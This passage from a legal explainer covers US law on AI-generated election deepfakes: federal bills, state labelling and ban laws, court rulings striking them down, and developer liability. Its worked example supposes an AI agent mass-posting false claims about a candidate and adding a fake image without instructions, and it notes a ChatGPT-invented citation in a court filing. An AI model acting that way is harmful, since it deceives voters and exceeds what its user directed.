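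The League of Women Voters and several voters had meanwhile sued Kramer and the companies that transmitted the calls. They sued under telephone law and the Voting Rights Act, which forbids people to intimidate, threaten or coerce voters. Kramer didn't answer the suit, so the federal court entered a default against him, which means it treats the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. The Voting Rights Act claim could matter well beyond telephone calls, because the law applies to anyone, whatever technology they use. But a plaintiff has to show intimidation, a threat or coercion, which would be very hard if a message merely misleads people about a candidate, as the volunteer's did.

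Carpenter faced no charges. He said he hadn't known how Kramer would use the recording, and none of the rules the FCC enforced applied to someone who only made the audio. ElevenLabs suspended the account used to make it under its own terms of use, and no regulator appears to have penalised the company.

The authorities pursued the person who ordered the call and the company that carried it, but not the person who made the audio or the developer whose software he used. This was sensible in this case, because Kramer chose the message, the audience and the false number, and Lingo had ignored a safeguard designed to catch callers like him. Enforcement also depended on telephone records that led investigators to Kramer. Someone who spread the same recording from anonymous accounts would have been harder to find and, under federal law, harder to punish.

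### Bills in Congress

Several bills would partly close the gap in section 30124. The broadest is the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in 2023 and again in 2025. It would prohibit anyone from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. The bill would probably make the fake Social Security video illegal, even if it carried a disclaimer or came from a super PAC. A candidate could sue for damages or a court order, so enforcement wouldn't depend on four votes at the FEC. The bill wouldn't cover the volunteer's false claim, because it applies to audio and images, not written messages.

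Others are narrower:

- The Candidate Voice Fraud Prohibition Act would ban certain deceptive AI audio that impersonates a candidate's voice, and would have the FEC write rules on what counts as satire.
- The REAL Political Advertisements Act would have the FEC define AI-generated content and write rules for AI labels on political ads.
- The QUIET Act would require robocalls and texts that use AI to imitate a human to disclose it at the start, with higher penalties for impersonation.

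A law requiring labels would mostly affect people who already intend to follow the rules. Lindenbaum and Broussard themselves said that a campaign running a negative ad is likely to include a required notice, but a rogue actor isn't. Kramer, who falsified a telephone number, is very unlikely to have started the call by disclosing that the voice was fake. A ban would at least let a court punish violators afterwards, but it would almost certainly face strict scrutiny.

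Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its session ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

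## State laws on AI depictions of candidates

While the federal bills are pending, most states have passed their own laws on political deepfakes. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with such laws in June 2026, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Twenty-eight require AI labels. The other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, prohibit some deepfakes even when they carry a label. California and Texas acted first, in 2019, and most of the others followed in 2024 or later. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also counts 31 states but lists Oregon as a fourth state with a ban.

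### What the laws have in common

Most of these laws cover realistic false depictions of a person. Michigan's definition of "materially deceptive media", which FindLaw reproduces, is typical. It covers AI-produced images, audio and video that falsely depict someone doing or saying something and that a reasonable viewer or listener would believe. It doesn't cover an ad that turns a candidate into a cartoon villain, or a real video that a campaign has cut misleadingly with ordinary editing software.

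States differ on what a person must have known or intended to be liable. Some punish only people who meant to deceive, while others also punish distributors who should have known that the content was fake. Some labelling laws don't require intent, because the offence is leaving out the label.

Many laws apply only shortly before an election, most commonly in the last 90 days. A short window restricts less speech, but a campaign can publish a fake just before the window opens. Campaigns can also produce fakes quickly. Shamy (2026) reports in *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* that a consulting firm needed one day to make a deepfake for Senator John Cornyn's campaign that showed Congressman Wesley Hunt parading a tiny dog.

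Most laws also make exceptions for satire, news reports and companies that only carry the content. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, adds that news broadcasters often have to tell viewers when they suspect a clip is AI-made. Minnesota's exception for carriers is narrower, protecting a broadcaster or cable system only when federal law requires it to air a candidate's ad.

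An ad can carry an AI label and still make false accusations. Under a Louisiana law from June 2026, a campaign for state office may show its opponent confessing to an invented crime as long as the ad has the required label. The opponent could still sue for defamation. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata, the hidden information stored with an image or recording.

Maryland's ban carries up to five years in prison, but it is hard to apply to an ordinary attack ad. Prosecutors must show that the person knowingly or recklessly used a deepfake to produce materially false information, with an aim such as influencing a voting decision. They must also show actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. The law doesn't define harm, so misleading people about a candidate may not be enough.

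According to the Wiley Rein alert, Montana and Virginia give people a trademark-like right in their own face and voice, and candidates can sue anyone who uses AI to depict them without permission.

### Five laws compared

| Law | Who can be liable | State of mind | Window | Penalty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, deepfake ban | Anyone who makes a deepfake video and also causes its publication | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | Within 30 days of an election | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine | Prosecutors; a person whom the violation harms can seek a court order |
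| Minnesota, deepfake ban | Anyone who spreads a deepfake or agrees to spread it | Knowledge or recklessness about whether it is fake, and intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and again once absentee voting starts | Usually up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine; more for repeat offenders | Prosecutors; the person depicted or an injured candidate can seek a court order |
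| Michigan, deceptive media law | Anyone who distributes an unlabelled deepfake or agrees to distribute it | Knowledge that it is false, and intent to harm a candidate and deceive voters | 90 days before an election | Up to 90 days in jail and a $500 fine for a first offence | Prosecutors; the person depicted, an injured candidate or a voters' group can seek a court order |
| California, AB 2355 | A committee that creates, first publishes or first distributes an unlabelled AI ad | None | None | Up to $5,000 per violation | The state's Fair Political Practices Commission |
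| Colorado, deepfake labelling law | Anyone who distributes an unlabelled deepfake of a candidate | Actual malice | 60 days before a primary, 90 days before a general election | At least $100 per violation, or at least 10% of any money spent on promotion | The candidate can sue; others can complain to the state |

These laws usually require the user to do more than type a prompt. Under the Texas Legislature's *Election Code*, a person commits the offence only by both creating the video and causing its publication. The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* covers only disseminating a deepfake or agreeing to disseminate one. Paul Carpenter, who made the fake Biden audio recording, would have a good defence under either law. The Texas law covers only video, and a Minnesota prosecutor would have to prove that he had agreed to help spread the recording, not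 just to produce it.

A second Michigan law is stricter with people who make ads. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* requires an AI label from any person or group that "creates, originally publishes, or originally distributes" certain ads. A freelancer who made an unlabelled ad could therefore be liable along with the campaign that ran it. The definition in FindLaw's *Michigan Compiled Laws, Chapter 169. Campaign Financing and Advertising § 169.259* covers any paid ad about a candidate or ballot question with an image, audio or video that AI wholly or substantially generated. The ad doesn't have to depict a real person, so an AI picture of an empty factory could need a label.

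The rules for people who share a deepfake vary widely by state. In Minnesota, a supporter who reposts a fake of a candidate during the period the law covers commits a crime if they know it is fake and want to hurt the candidate's chances. California's AB 2355 and Michigan's labelling law cover only those who create or first spread the ad. The Texas law applies only if the same person made and published the video, which could help a candidate whose consultant made it. But Texas also holds people responsible for directing or encouraging someone else's offence, so a candidate who ordered the video would have a weak defence.

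Someone who pays for a deepfake is easier to hold liable. Minnesota's and Michigan's laws both cover agreements to distribute one, and in most states the depicted candidate can sue whoever paid for or sponsored the ad.

Minnesota's law has no general exemption for platforms, but a platform rarely intends to injure a particular candidate and could also invoke Section 230. Maryland's legislators avoided a conflict with Section 230. The state's election administrator can ask a court to order the removal of false voting information, but not from an online service that only hosts other people's posts.

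None of the five laws gives the developer a duty of its own. Texas and Minnesota don't expressly exempt developers, but they hardly need to, because a developer normally doesn't publish what its customers make and doesn't intend to injure the candidate. AB 2355 leaves developers out by covering only committees. Colorado's law comes closest to addressing them. It requires whoever distributes a deepfake to include metadata identifying the tool that made it, along with the date and time. This could lead an investigator to the developer's records, but it doesn't make the developer liable. Michigan's labelling law leaves the most room for argument, since a model arguably "creates" the ad. The developer could answer that it supplied only a clip, which the customer turned into an ad by paying to run it.

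The bans in Minnesota and Texas also differ less from labelling laws than they appear to. Minnesota's ban covers only deepfakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them, and a large label across the screen might prevent that belief. Texas's ban requires intent to deceive, and a clear label is good evidence that the maker had no such intent. A label isn't a complete defence in either state, but it would make prosecution much harder.

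Under Michigan's deceptive media law, even a candidate with a strong case will probably not get a court order until after the election. The law lets the candidate seek a permanent order but not a preliminary one, which judges can issue within days. This restriction protects speakers from hasty rulings against lawful speech.

### How California decides what needs a label

California's AB 2355, which took effect in January 2025, requires a label on any ad containing an image, audio or video that AI "generated or substantially altered". Content meets this definition if AI made it entirely and it would falsely appear authentic, or if AI changed it enough to give a reasonable person a fundamentally different understanding of it. Cosmetic changes such as cropping and colour correction don't count. The Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's campaign finance and ethics rules,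 must decide how to apply the law.

A campaign that used AI to remove a lamp post from behind its candidate's head probably wouldn't need a label, but one that used AI to add 5,000 people to a half-empty rally probably would, because voters would get a very different idea of the candidate's support. In cases between these, the campaign has to judge what a reasonable person would conclude, and the commission may later disagree.

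Adam Silver, the commission's chair, defended this kind of distinction in Campaigns & Elections' *California’s Top Politics Watchdog on AI and Influencers* (2026). The commission had sought advice from campaign consultants, political lawyers and good-government groups, and Silver thought the result would be straightforward to apply. He expected a rule requiring a label for any use of AI to backfire, even though it would avoid difficult decisions, because the label would appear on every ad and voters would either ignore it or assume that AI was running the whole campaign. Consultants already complain that differing state rules make it hard to use AI for plainly harmless purposes such as stock photos.

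Silver also rejected a very narrow rule, because the public would not get information it reasonably expects and would trust the commission less. He was concerned about speech too, because a label comes between the campaign and the voter and can change how the voter takes the message.

His argument against universal labels is persuasive, because putting the same label on a retouched background and an invented confession would not help voters tell the two apart. The drawback of a selective rule is that the campaign is the first to decide whether its own ad needs a label, and a campaign that has invented a confession has a strong incentive to decide that it doesn't.

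The commission has no power over federal campaigns, so AB 2355 wouldn't apply to the opponent's campaign in the worked example, even if that campaign made an unlabelled deepfake of its own. Silver suggested that states could agree on model wording while the FEC lacks a quorum.

Silver also worries about trend simulation, which is closer to what the volunteer did. A client pays agencies to post thousands of video clips at once without revealing the payment. The platform's ranking system counts the burst as real public interest and shows the clips to more people. Silver thought the practice deceptive but knew of no political case that had reached the commission. An AI label wouldn't address the practice, because the clips can be entirely genuine.

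### Complaints and letters in the 2026 campaign

The best-known test of a state ban came from Texas. State Representative Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint on September 19 against the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick. Leggio (2026) reports in *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* that Patrick's campaign had released two ads with AI-generated videos of Goodwin. She gave the Travis County Sheriff's Office a sworn statement that the person in the video wasn't her. Walker describes a scene in which the fake Goodwin attends a football game in a shirt that says "taxes" instead of "Texas".

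The two sides disagreed about when the 30-day window opened. Patrick's campaign counted back from election day, November 3, which put the start at October 4, more than two weeks after Goodwin filed her complaint. Goodwin counted back from October 19, when in-person early voting began. By her count, the window opened on September 19, the day she filed. The posts were still public that day, and Patrick's account removed them the next day.

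Patrick's reading is safer, because the statute refers to "an election", not to the start of voting, and courts usually resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Goodwin's reading has a sensible purpose, since a fake can influence people as soon as they can vote. Even if a court had accepted it, though, she would have had to show that leaving up an older post counts as causing its publication within the window. Minnesota's legislature avoided the problem by tying its window to absentee voting, which starts 46 days before an election there. Posts online on September 19 would have fallen within that window.

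Patrick's spokesman also called the ads "an obvious parody". The Texas ban has no separate exception for parody, so this defence depends on the ban's requirement of an intent to deceive. The joke on the shirt supports the defence, but viewers can recognise a joke about taxes and still believe that Goodwin went to the game and wore the shirt.

Goodwin won the election, and Patrick conceded that night, according to Vasquez (2026) in *Vikki Goodwin defeats Dan Patrick in Texas lieutenant governor race*. No charge against Patrick appears to have become public. State Representative James Talarico's *H.B. No. 2795*, proposed the previous year, would have removed the 30-day limit and made the argument over dates unnecessary, but it didn't become law. In 2026 Talarico ran for the US Senate, and opponents' AI ads also depicted him.

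In Wisconsin, the Democratic candidate Rebecca Cooke relied on defamation law after her opponent, US Representative Derrick Van Orden, repeatedly posted AI videos in which she appeared to speak. Lehr (2026), in *Cooke Campaign Demands Van Orden Stop Using AI Deepfake Attack Ads*, reports that her lawyers singled out one video in a letter dated September 30. In the video, a fake Cooke says she is running for Congress to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". The lawyers demanded that Van Orden stop, and they argued that defamation law "fills the gaps" in Wisconsin's legislation on AI fakes. Van Orden responded by posting an AI video of a duck shouting "Cease and desist!"

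A labelling law would have done little for Cooke because X had automatically marked the videos as made with Grok Imagine, its AI video generator. Defamation law applies even to labelled content. As a candidate, she would have had to prove actual malice, which is easier with a deepfake than with most false claims because anyone who knowingly posts one knows that the speech was never given. Her main difficulty would have been showing that reasonable viewers took the words as hers. Viewers were unlikely to believe that a politician had declared support for corruption, and the label made the video even less believable.

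Cooke defeated Van Orden in November (CBS News, *Rebecca Cooke defeats GOP Rep. Derrick Van Orden*, 2026). She could still sue, but winning a seat in Congress would make it harder to prove serious damage to her reputation.

A campaign in Michigan can obey the state's labelling law and still publish a startling fake. Hermani (2026), in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan’s new deepfake law ready?*, describes a June ad from Aric Nesbitt, a Republican candidate for governor. It showed him driving a tractor towards Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who had fallen to the ground. An AI version of the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, then read out a label saying that the events hadn't happened, which was all that Michigan law required. Another Republican candidate, Perry Johnson, used AI to show himself dodging a rival's punches. By mid-July, Nesbitt had left the race, and AI ads in the state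 had led to only one campaign finance complaint.

Arizona allows a candidate to ask a court to declare that a recording is fake. The ruling carries no penalty, but the candidate can show it to voters and reporters, and it restricts speech less than an order to take the recording down. A dispute in the suburbs east of Phoenix led to a possible test of the law in September.

North Carolina had no comparable law in August, when Jessica Bichler, a Democratic candidate for the state senate, sent the incumbent, Michael Lee, a warning letter over AI ads. Her dispute shows what a candidate can do without such a law. The Mississippi attorney general's warning to Scott Colom had a much clearer effect, since Colom agreed to delete his ads. A state official who can go to court is more intimidating than an opponent's lawyer, particularly to a campaign that wants to avoid a dispute over its ads in October.

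### Why the volunteer's messages mostly fall outside these laws

The volunteer's 50,000 posts make a false claim about the candidate in plain text, and none are written in the candidate's voice or show the candidate's face. The deepfake laws in Texas, Michigan and Minnesota don't cover such posts, however many there are. Texas's law covers only video, Michigan's covers images, audio and video, and Minnesota's covers recordings and images but not ordinary written statements.

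If the AI agent had attached a realistic picture of the candidate taking an envelope of cash to one of its posts, Minnesota's ban could apply to anyone who knowingly spread the picture in that state during the window. A fake screenshot of a post by the candidate might also count, because it is an electronic image that appears to record the candidate's own words. The cash picture wouldn't violate the Texas ban, and it would need a label under Michigan's rule for paid ads only if somebody paid to promote it.

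The Michigan Legislature's *2023 PA 0263* (2023) requires certain prerecorded campaign calls to state that AI generated them, even if they don't imitate a real person's voice. A similar rule could cover written posts, but it would have to account for the many campaigns that use AI to tidy up honest messages.

A bill before the Texas Legislature in 2025 would have extended the state's ban to images, audio and "written text" made or modified with generative AI. It didn't pass. Including text would have closed the gap that the volunteer benefits from, but it would also have made AI-assisted speeches, leaflets and letters subject to a criminal law. A legislature that wanted to include text would need to define deception carefully. A court can check whether a candidate really did what a video shows, but there is no such simple test for a written accusation, and courts would soon be deciding whether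 ordinary political claims were true.

Texas also has an older offence of misrepresenting one's identity in a campaign communication to injure a candidate or influence an election. It covers text, whether or not AI wrote it. If the race were in Texas and the volunteer's agent had posed as a nurse and a veteran, this offence would fit the conduct better than the deepfake ban. But it might not survive a constitutional challenge. In 2024 the state's highest criminal court struck down a neighbouring provision on disguising a message's source. That case, described in the Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024), involved a Democratic activist accused of posing as Republican candidates in text messages.

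The worked example also concerns a seat in Congress, and state rules may not apply to federal candidates. Minnesota and Michigan expressly include them, but Elias Law Group, a law firm that advises campaigns, warns that the Federal Election Campaign Act may override Michigan's rules for federal candidates. Louisiana's labelling law excludes them. A state may therefore require a label on a deepfake of a candidate for governor but not on one of a candidate for Congress.

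Defamation is still the targeted candidate's most natural claim under state law because it covers written words, applies to unpaid posts and isn't limited to a set period before an election. But the candidate would have to prove actual malice, and the volunteer's failure to check the statement probably isn't enough.

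## Court challenges to the state laws

Federal courts in California, Hawaii and Montana have struck down or blocked state deepfake laws on free speech grounds, and a second California law failed because it conflicted with Section 230. Judges have also cited defamation law as a reason states may not need deepfake laws at all. Minnesota's ban is still in force, but the courts there haven't decided whether it is constitutional.

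Some of these rulings are more final than others. A summary judgment decides a case without a trial, when the important facts aren't in dispute. A preliminary injunction only blocks a law while the case continues, and the judge has to predict who will win.

| Case and date | Law | Ruling | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kohls v. Bonta*, August 5, 2025 | California's AB 2655, which made platforms remove deepfakes | Summary judgment: Section 230 overrides the law | Permanent injunction; California has appealed |
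| *Kohls v. Bonta*, August 29, 2025 | California's AB 2839, a ban on deceptive election media | Summary judgment: unconstitutional | Permanent injunction for the three plaintiffs only |
| *X Corp. v. Ellison*, December 2025 | Minnesota's deepfake ban | X can't bring its Section 230 claim; free speech claim undecided | Law stays in force |
| *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, January 30, 2026 | Hawaii's Act 191 | Summary judgment: unconstitutional | State officials can't enforce the Act |
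| *Kohls v. Ellison*, February 9, 2026 | Minnesota's deepfake ban | Appeals court upholds refusal of a preliminary injunction | Law stays in force |
| Dan Bartel's suit, September 16, 2026 | Montana's labelling law | Preliminary injunction: probably unconstitutional | Bartel and one political committee |

The narrow orders reflect *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally can't block a policy for everyone when protecting the plaintiffs would be enough. Another Californian who posts a deepfake can't rely on the AB 2839 injunction, but can ask a different judge to follow the same reasoning. The injunctions bind only state officials, not the private individuals and groups that some of these laws allow to sue.

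### The Harris parody and California's ban

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad for Vice President Kamala Harris. An AI imitation of Harris's voice in the video called her "the ultimate diversity hire", according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page published by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Kohls labelled the video a parody. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it, and on September 17 he signed AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued the same day, and others, including the satirical website the Babylon Bee, later joined him. The case didn't include AB 2355, California's labelling law for committees.

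*Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, describes AB 2839 as banning altered audio or video that a reasonable person would think authentic, if it showed a candidate saying or doing something the candidate hadn't and was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. The ban also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in a result. Anyone who received such content could seek damages, even from a person who had only republished it.

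Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny to AB 2839 because he found that it discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. It discriminated by content because it applied only to certain election subjects and depended on whether the material was true. It discriminated by viewpoint because it punished only fakes that hurt a candidate. A fake video of a candidate rescuing a drowning child would have been legal, but one of the candidate walking past the child might not have been. It discriminated by speaker because candidates could post labelled fakes of themselves, and broadcasters and websites were exempt from damages.

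California compared AB 2839 to laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment has long allowed. Mendez thought it went well beyond them. Defamation law compensates people for harm to their reputation, whereas AB 2839 covered content that was merely likely to cause harm, including to a candidate's chances of winning. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie or suffered an injury. Mendez objected most to letting any recipient sue, which he expected to encourage malicious lawsuits.

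The judge accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting its elections, and cited evidence that deepfakes can confuse voters or keep them from voting. But he found that the state hadn't shown that less restrictive measures would fail. People harmed by a fake can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. The legislature could have limited the law to lies that actually interfere with, coerce or intimidate voters, or to false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could have allowed only candidates who were harmed to sue. It could also have funded public education about AI instead of restricting speech. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, X's system for letting users add corrections to posts, as a solution already in use.

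A law with those limits might still apply to the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, which told people not to vote, but it wouldn't apply to an invented speech about Social Security.

AB 2839 allowed satire that carried a notice saying it had been manipulated, but the notice had to be so large that it would have filled the screen in many of the plaintiffs' videos. "Put simply, a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke," Mendez wrote. California asked him to apply the milder test for campaign finance disclosures. He refused because the state was altering a creative work, not just telling voters who had paid for an ad. He added that even a pure transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. That reasoning could make AI label requirements for serious ads harder to defend too.

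The label requirement would have failed even without the size rule, because California would still have required labels on jokes but not on other deceptive media that might do more harm.

Mendez also found the law too vague. He imagined a satirical video of a candidate calling for open borders, which might please the candidate's supporters and offend other voters, so nobody could say beforehand whether the video was likely to harm the candidate's chances. Even the state's lawyer, when asked in court, took no position on whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video.

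### Why the law for platforms failed

AB 2655 would have required large platforms to let users report political deepfakes and to remove those that users reported, according to MediaPost's *California To Court*. It exempted satire and parody. The removal duty applied close to elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrides AB 2655. Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents X, had argued that AB 2655 treated platforms as the publishers of other people's content and replaced their judgement with the state's. Choosing whether to keep or remove a post is a publisher's decision, so penalising a platform for leaving up a user's deepfake treats the platform as the deepfake's publisher, which Section 230 forbids. Mendez therefore did not need to decide whether AB 2655 also violated the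 First Amendment.

Congress could amend Section 230 to let states require platforms to remove content, but it can't change the First Amendment by passing an ordinary law. Kohls made his own videos, so he had to rely on the First Amendment to defend them.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in September 2025. The state filed its opening brief in January 2026, and X, the video platform Rumble, the Babylon Bee and the other plaintiffs answered in March. Eleven outside briefs supported them. Some plaintiffs also argued that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment, which would give the judges another reason to keep it blocked. The Ninth Circuit doesn't appear to have ruled yet. The appeal concerns AB 2655, so a win for California wouldn't by itself revive AB 2839.

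### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's Act 191 punished people who, between February of an election year and the general election, recklessly distributed deceptive media about a candidate or ballot question. It covered anyone who disregarded the risk of hurting a candidate's chances or changing how people voted, even if they neither intended nor caused harm. In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found the Act unconstitutional for much the same reasons as AB 2839.

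The Act was unusually broad. It covered media made with any "digital technology", a term it didn't define, and the state's lawyer conceded that it extended to a private message seen by only one person. One of the plaintiffs, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs, one of which read "Satire and parody require labels". To post them legally, she would have had to label each image in letters at least as large as the largest text in it.

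The experts disagreed about whether corrections work. Hawaii's expert thought deepfakes spread too quickly for corrections to catch up. The plaintiffs' expert replied that this is equally true of false written claims, and cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checking reduced the spread of misinformation. Judge Shanlyn Park considered targeted corrections a viable alternative. Both experts agreed that teaching people to recognise deepfakes would help, although Hawaii's expert warned that it would take more resources than a ban. Park answered that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency.

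Hawaii also conceded that its existing defamation law already covered much of what the Act restricted. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire over an overly broad law.

Montana required AI labels on certain negative ads. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that Judge Susan Watters stopped the state from enforcing the law against Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and the Accountability in State Government PAC, whose advertising he coordinates. Watters thought they had good reason to fear enforcement because of complaints during the primary and the actions of Montana's commissioner of political practices. Her order let them run the ads they had planned for the general election.

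The Montana order suggests that requiring a label instead of banning deepfakes may not protect a state law from constitutional challenge. But a law that covers only negative ads has a weakness that other labelling laws may not share, because it burdens attacks on a candidate and not praise. A rule covering every realistic AI fake in an ad, whether it helped or hurt the candidate, would avoid that objection.

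### Minnesota's law survives for now

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's deepfake ban, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator. To have standing to sue, they had to show a realistic threat that officials would enforce the law against them. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit concluded that Kohls faced no such threat, because Minnesota's law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe and he had told viewers that his videos were parodies.

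Franson had reposted the Harris video from Elon Musk's account, and neither she nor Musk identified it as a parody. She had standing because viewers might well have believed the video was real. The plaintiffs had evidence that a sitting governor and a US senator considered it realistic. But Franson, who had voted for the ban, waited more than sixteen months after the legislature passed it to ask for a preliminary injunction. The court refused her request because of the delay and didn't decide whether the law was constitutional.

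The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) asked the full court to reconsider, objecting that the word "parody" appeared in the video's title but not in the video itself, and that the statute has no exception for labelled parody. The criticism is fair because a title is easily lost when people share a video, and X users reposted this one more than 240,000 times. On the court's reading, the same video was lawful on Kohls's channel but might have been criminal on Franson's account. Anyone who shares a video without its label takes on the legal risk if they also have the knowledge and intent the law requires.

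The Eighth Circuit denied the petition. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) says the case is on hold for possible coordination with a similar suit by X. It also says the judge excluded a declaration by one of Minnesota's experts, who had concluded that counterspeech couldn't deal with deepfakes. The declaration cited an article that ChatGPT had invented.

MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that in December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed the Section 230 claim in X's suit because nothing showed that the company spread deepfakes in order to injure a candidate or influence an election. X's lawyer admitted this. The law's intent requirement therefore protects X from prosecution but also prevents it from using Section 230 to challenge the law. X's First Amendment claim remains undecided.

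### What makes a law more likely to survive

None of these courts upheld a deepfake law on the merits, so the rulings show more clearly what to avoid than what is safe. A ban is harder to defend than a label requirement, but the details of either can decide the case. Requirements to put large labels on satire failed in California and Hawaii, and a label requirement for negative ads is failing in Montana. In Minnesota, Kohls had labeled his videos voluntarily, which put them outside the law and left him unable to challenge it.

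A strict intent requirement excludes people who share a fake by mistake, but it isn't enough on its own, because Mendez held that the First Amendment can protect even a deliberate lie that does no legally recognised harm. Requiring actual harm would answer that objection and make the law less vague. Allowing only the injured person to sue would bring the law closer to defamation.

A state law that requires platforms to remove deepfakes conflicts with Section 230, but if legislators exempt platforms and broadcasters by name, a court may find that the law discriminates between speakers, as Mendez and Park both did. Minnesota's intent requirement is more promising because it protects most platforms without naming them.

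The safest law would probably punish knowing lies about how to vote, along with realistic fakes that someone passes off as genuine and that cause actual harm. It would be easier to defend in court than AB 2839, but it would add little to what defamation law already does about fakes of candidates.

### The argument for the laws, and the reply

Defenders of deepfake laws point out that governments already punish some lies. Fraud and defamation have never had full constitutional protection, and states can penalise people who deceive voters about the time or place of an election. A convincing fake of a candidate resembles all of these in some way. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported California in the case, also compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and exploiting a person's likeness, though it conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly".

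Defenders of label requirements can rely on *Citizens United*, which applied exacting scrutiny to disclaimers on political ads. This argument is strongest for a law like AB 2355, which does not apply to ordinary satirists and gives voters factual information about an ad. But Mendez's remark about transparency rules suggests that some judges would apply strict scrutiny even to that law. Courts have applied the milder exacting scrutiny mainly to disclosures of who is speaking and who is paying. AI labels disclose how the ad was made, and an appeals court may have to decide whether the milder test applies to them too.

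Opponents reply that corrections and existing lawsuits are enough. Strict scrutiny favors them because the state must prove that these alternatives would fail, not merely that a ban would be easier. Neither California nor Hawaii proved this. Act 191's legislative history did not show that Hawaii's legislators had considered alternatives, and Park found no explicit research support for their claim that deepfakes lead to election violence. A state with stronger evidence might do better in court.

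The reply is convincing for parody and for fakes that appear months before an election. It is much less convincing for a realistic fake released the night before, when a correction may reach voters too late and a defamation suit certainly can't be resolved in time. A law that covered only fakes presented as real in the last days before an election would be easier to justify than any of the laws the courts have blocked.

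### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Federal legislation could also override state deepfake laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The order also told White House advisers to recommend a law overriding state AI rules that conflict with the administration's policy. It listed subjects the recommended law should leave to the states, including child safety and state governments' own use of AI. Elections aren't on the list, though the order left room to add other subjects. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so election deepfake laws remain valid unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. Proposals for a federal override continued in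 2026, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed one.

The effect of such a law on state election rules would depend on its wording. If it overrode only state rules on how developers build and test models, laws against distributing deepfakes would survive. If it overrode every state law that regulates AI, a statute specifically about AI-made campaign ads would be at risk, but defamation law would probably be safe because it applies regardless of the technology used. Shapanka observed in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states. An override without a federal replacement would leave campaigns and candidates with even fewer specific rules.

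### Effects on users, sharers and platforms

The rulings make little difference to the volunteer's 50,000 posts, because the deepfake laws mostly don't cover plain text. They would matter more if the AI agent had attached the fake picture of the candidate taking an envelope of cash. California couldn't make a platform remove the picture while the injunction against AB 2655 stands. If other judges follow Mendez on AB 2839, people who reposted it wouldn't face suits under that law. Hawaii's Act wouldn't have helped the candidate pursue the developer, because it exempted companies that provide the technology used to make a deepfake.

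That leaves mainly the volunteer. If the volunteer asked for the picture, the candidate could prove actual malice fairly easily. If the AI agent added the picture without instructions and the volunteer never looked at it, the candidate might find that nobody had the state of mind defamation law requires. The candidate's quickest option would be to ask the platforms to remove the picture under their own rules, though they could refuse.

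## Whether the company behind the model can be liable

If the volunteer didn't know the claim was false, the targeted candidate has good reason to consider suing the developer. Its model wrote the posts, it can afford to pay damages, and it is much easier to find than whoever runs 200 accounts. No US court appears to have held a developer liable for campaign content that a user requested, so the best guides are cases about investment scams, chatbots that invented accusations, and a teenager's suicide.

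### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* sets out the three-part test that a company invoking Section 230 has to meet. A chatbot's developer probably provides an interactive computer service, and a defamation suit clearly treats it as the publisher of the disputed text. Most of the argument is about whether another information content provider supplied that text.

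A provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content. One post can therefore have two providers, so naming the volunteer as an author wouldn't be enough to protect the developer. Tushnet (2026) explains in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that, under the Ninth Circuit's test, a website helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Inventing a false accusation would meet that test, but correcting its spelling would not.

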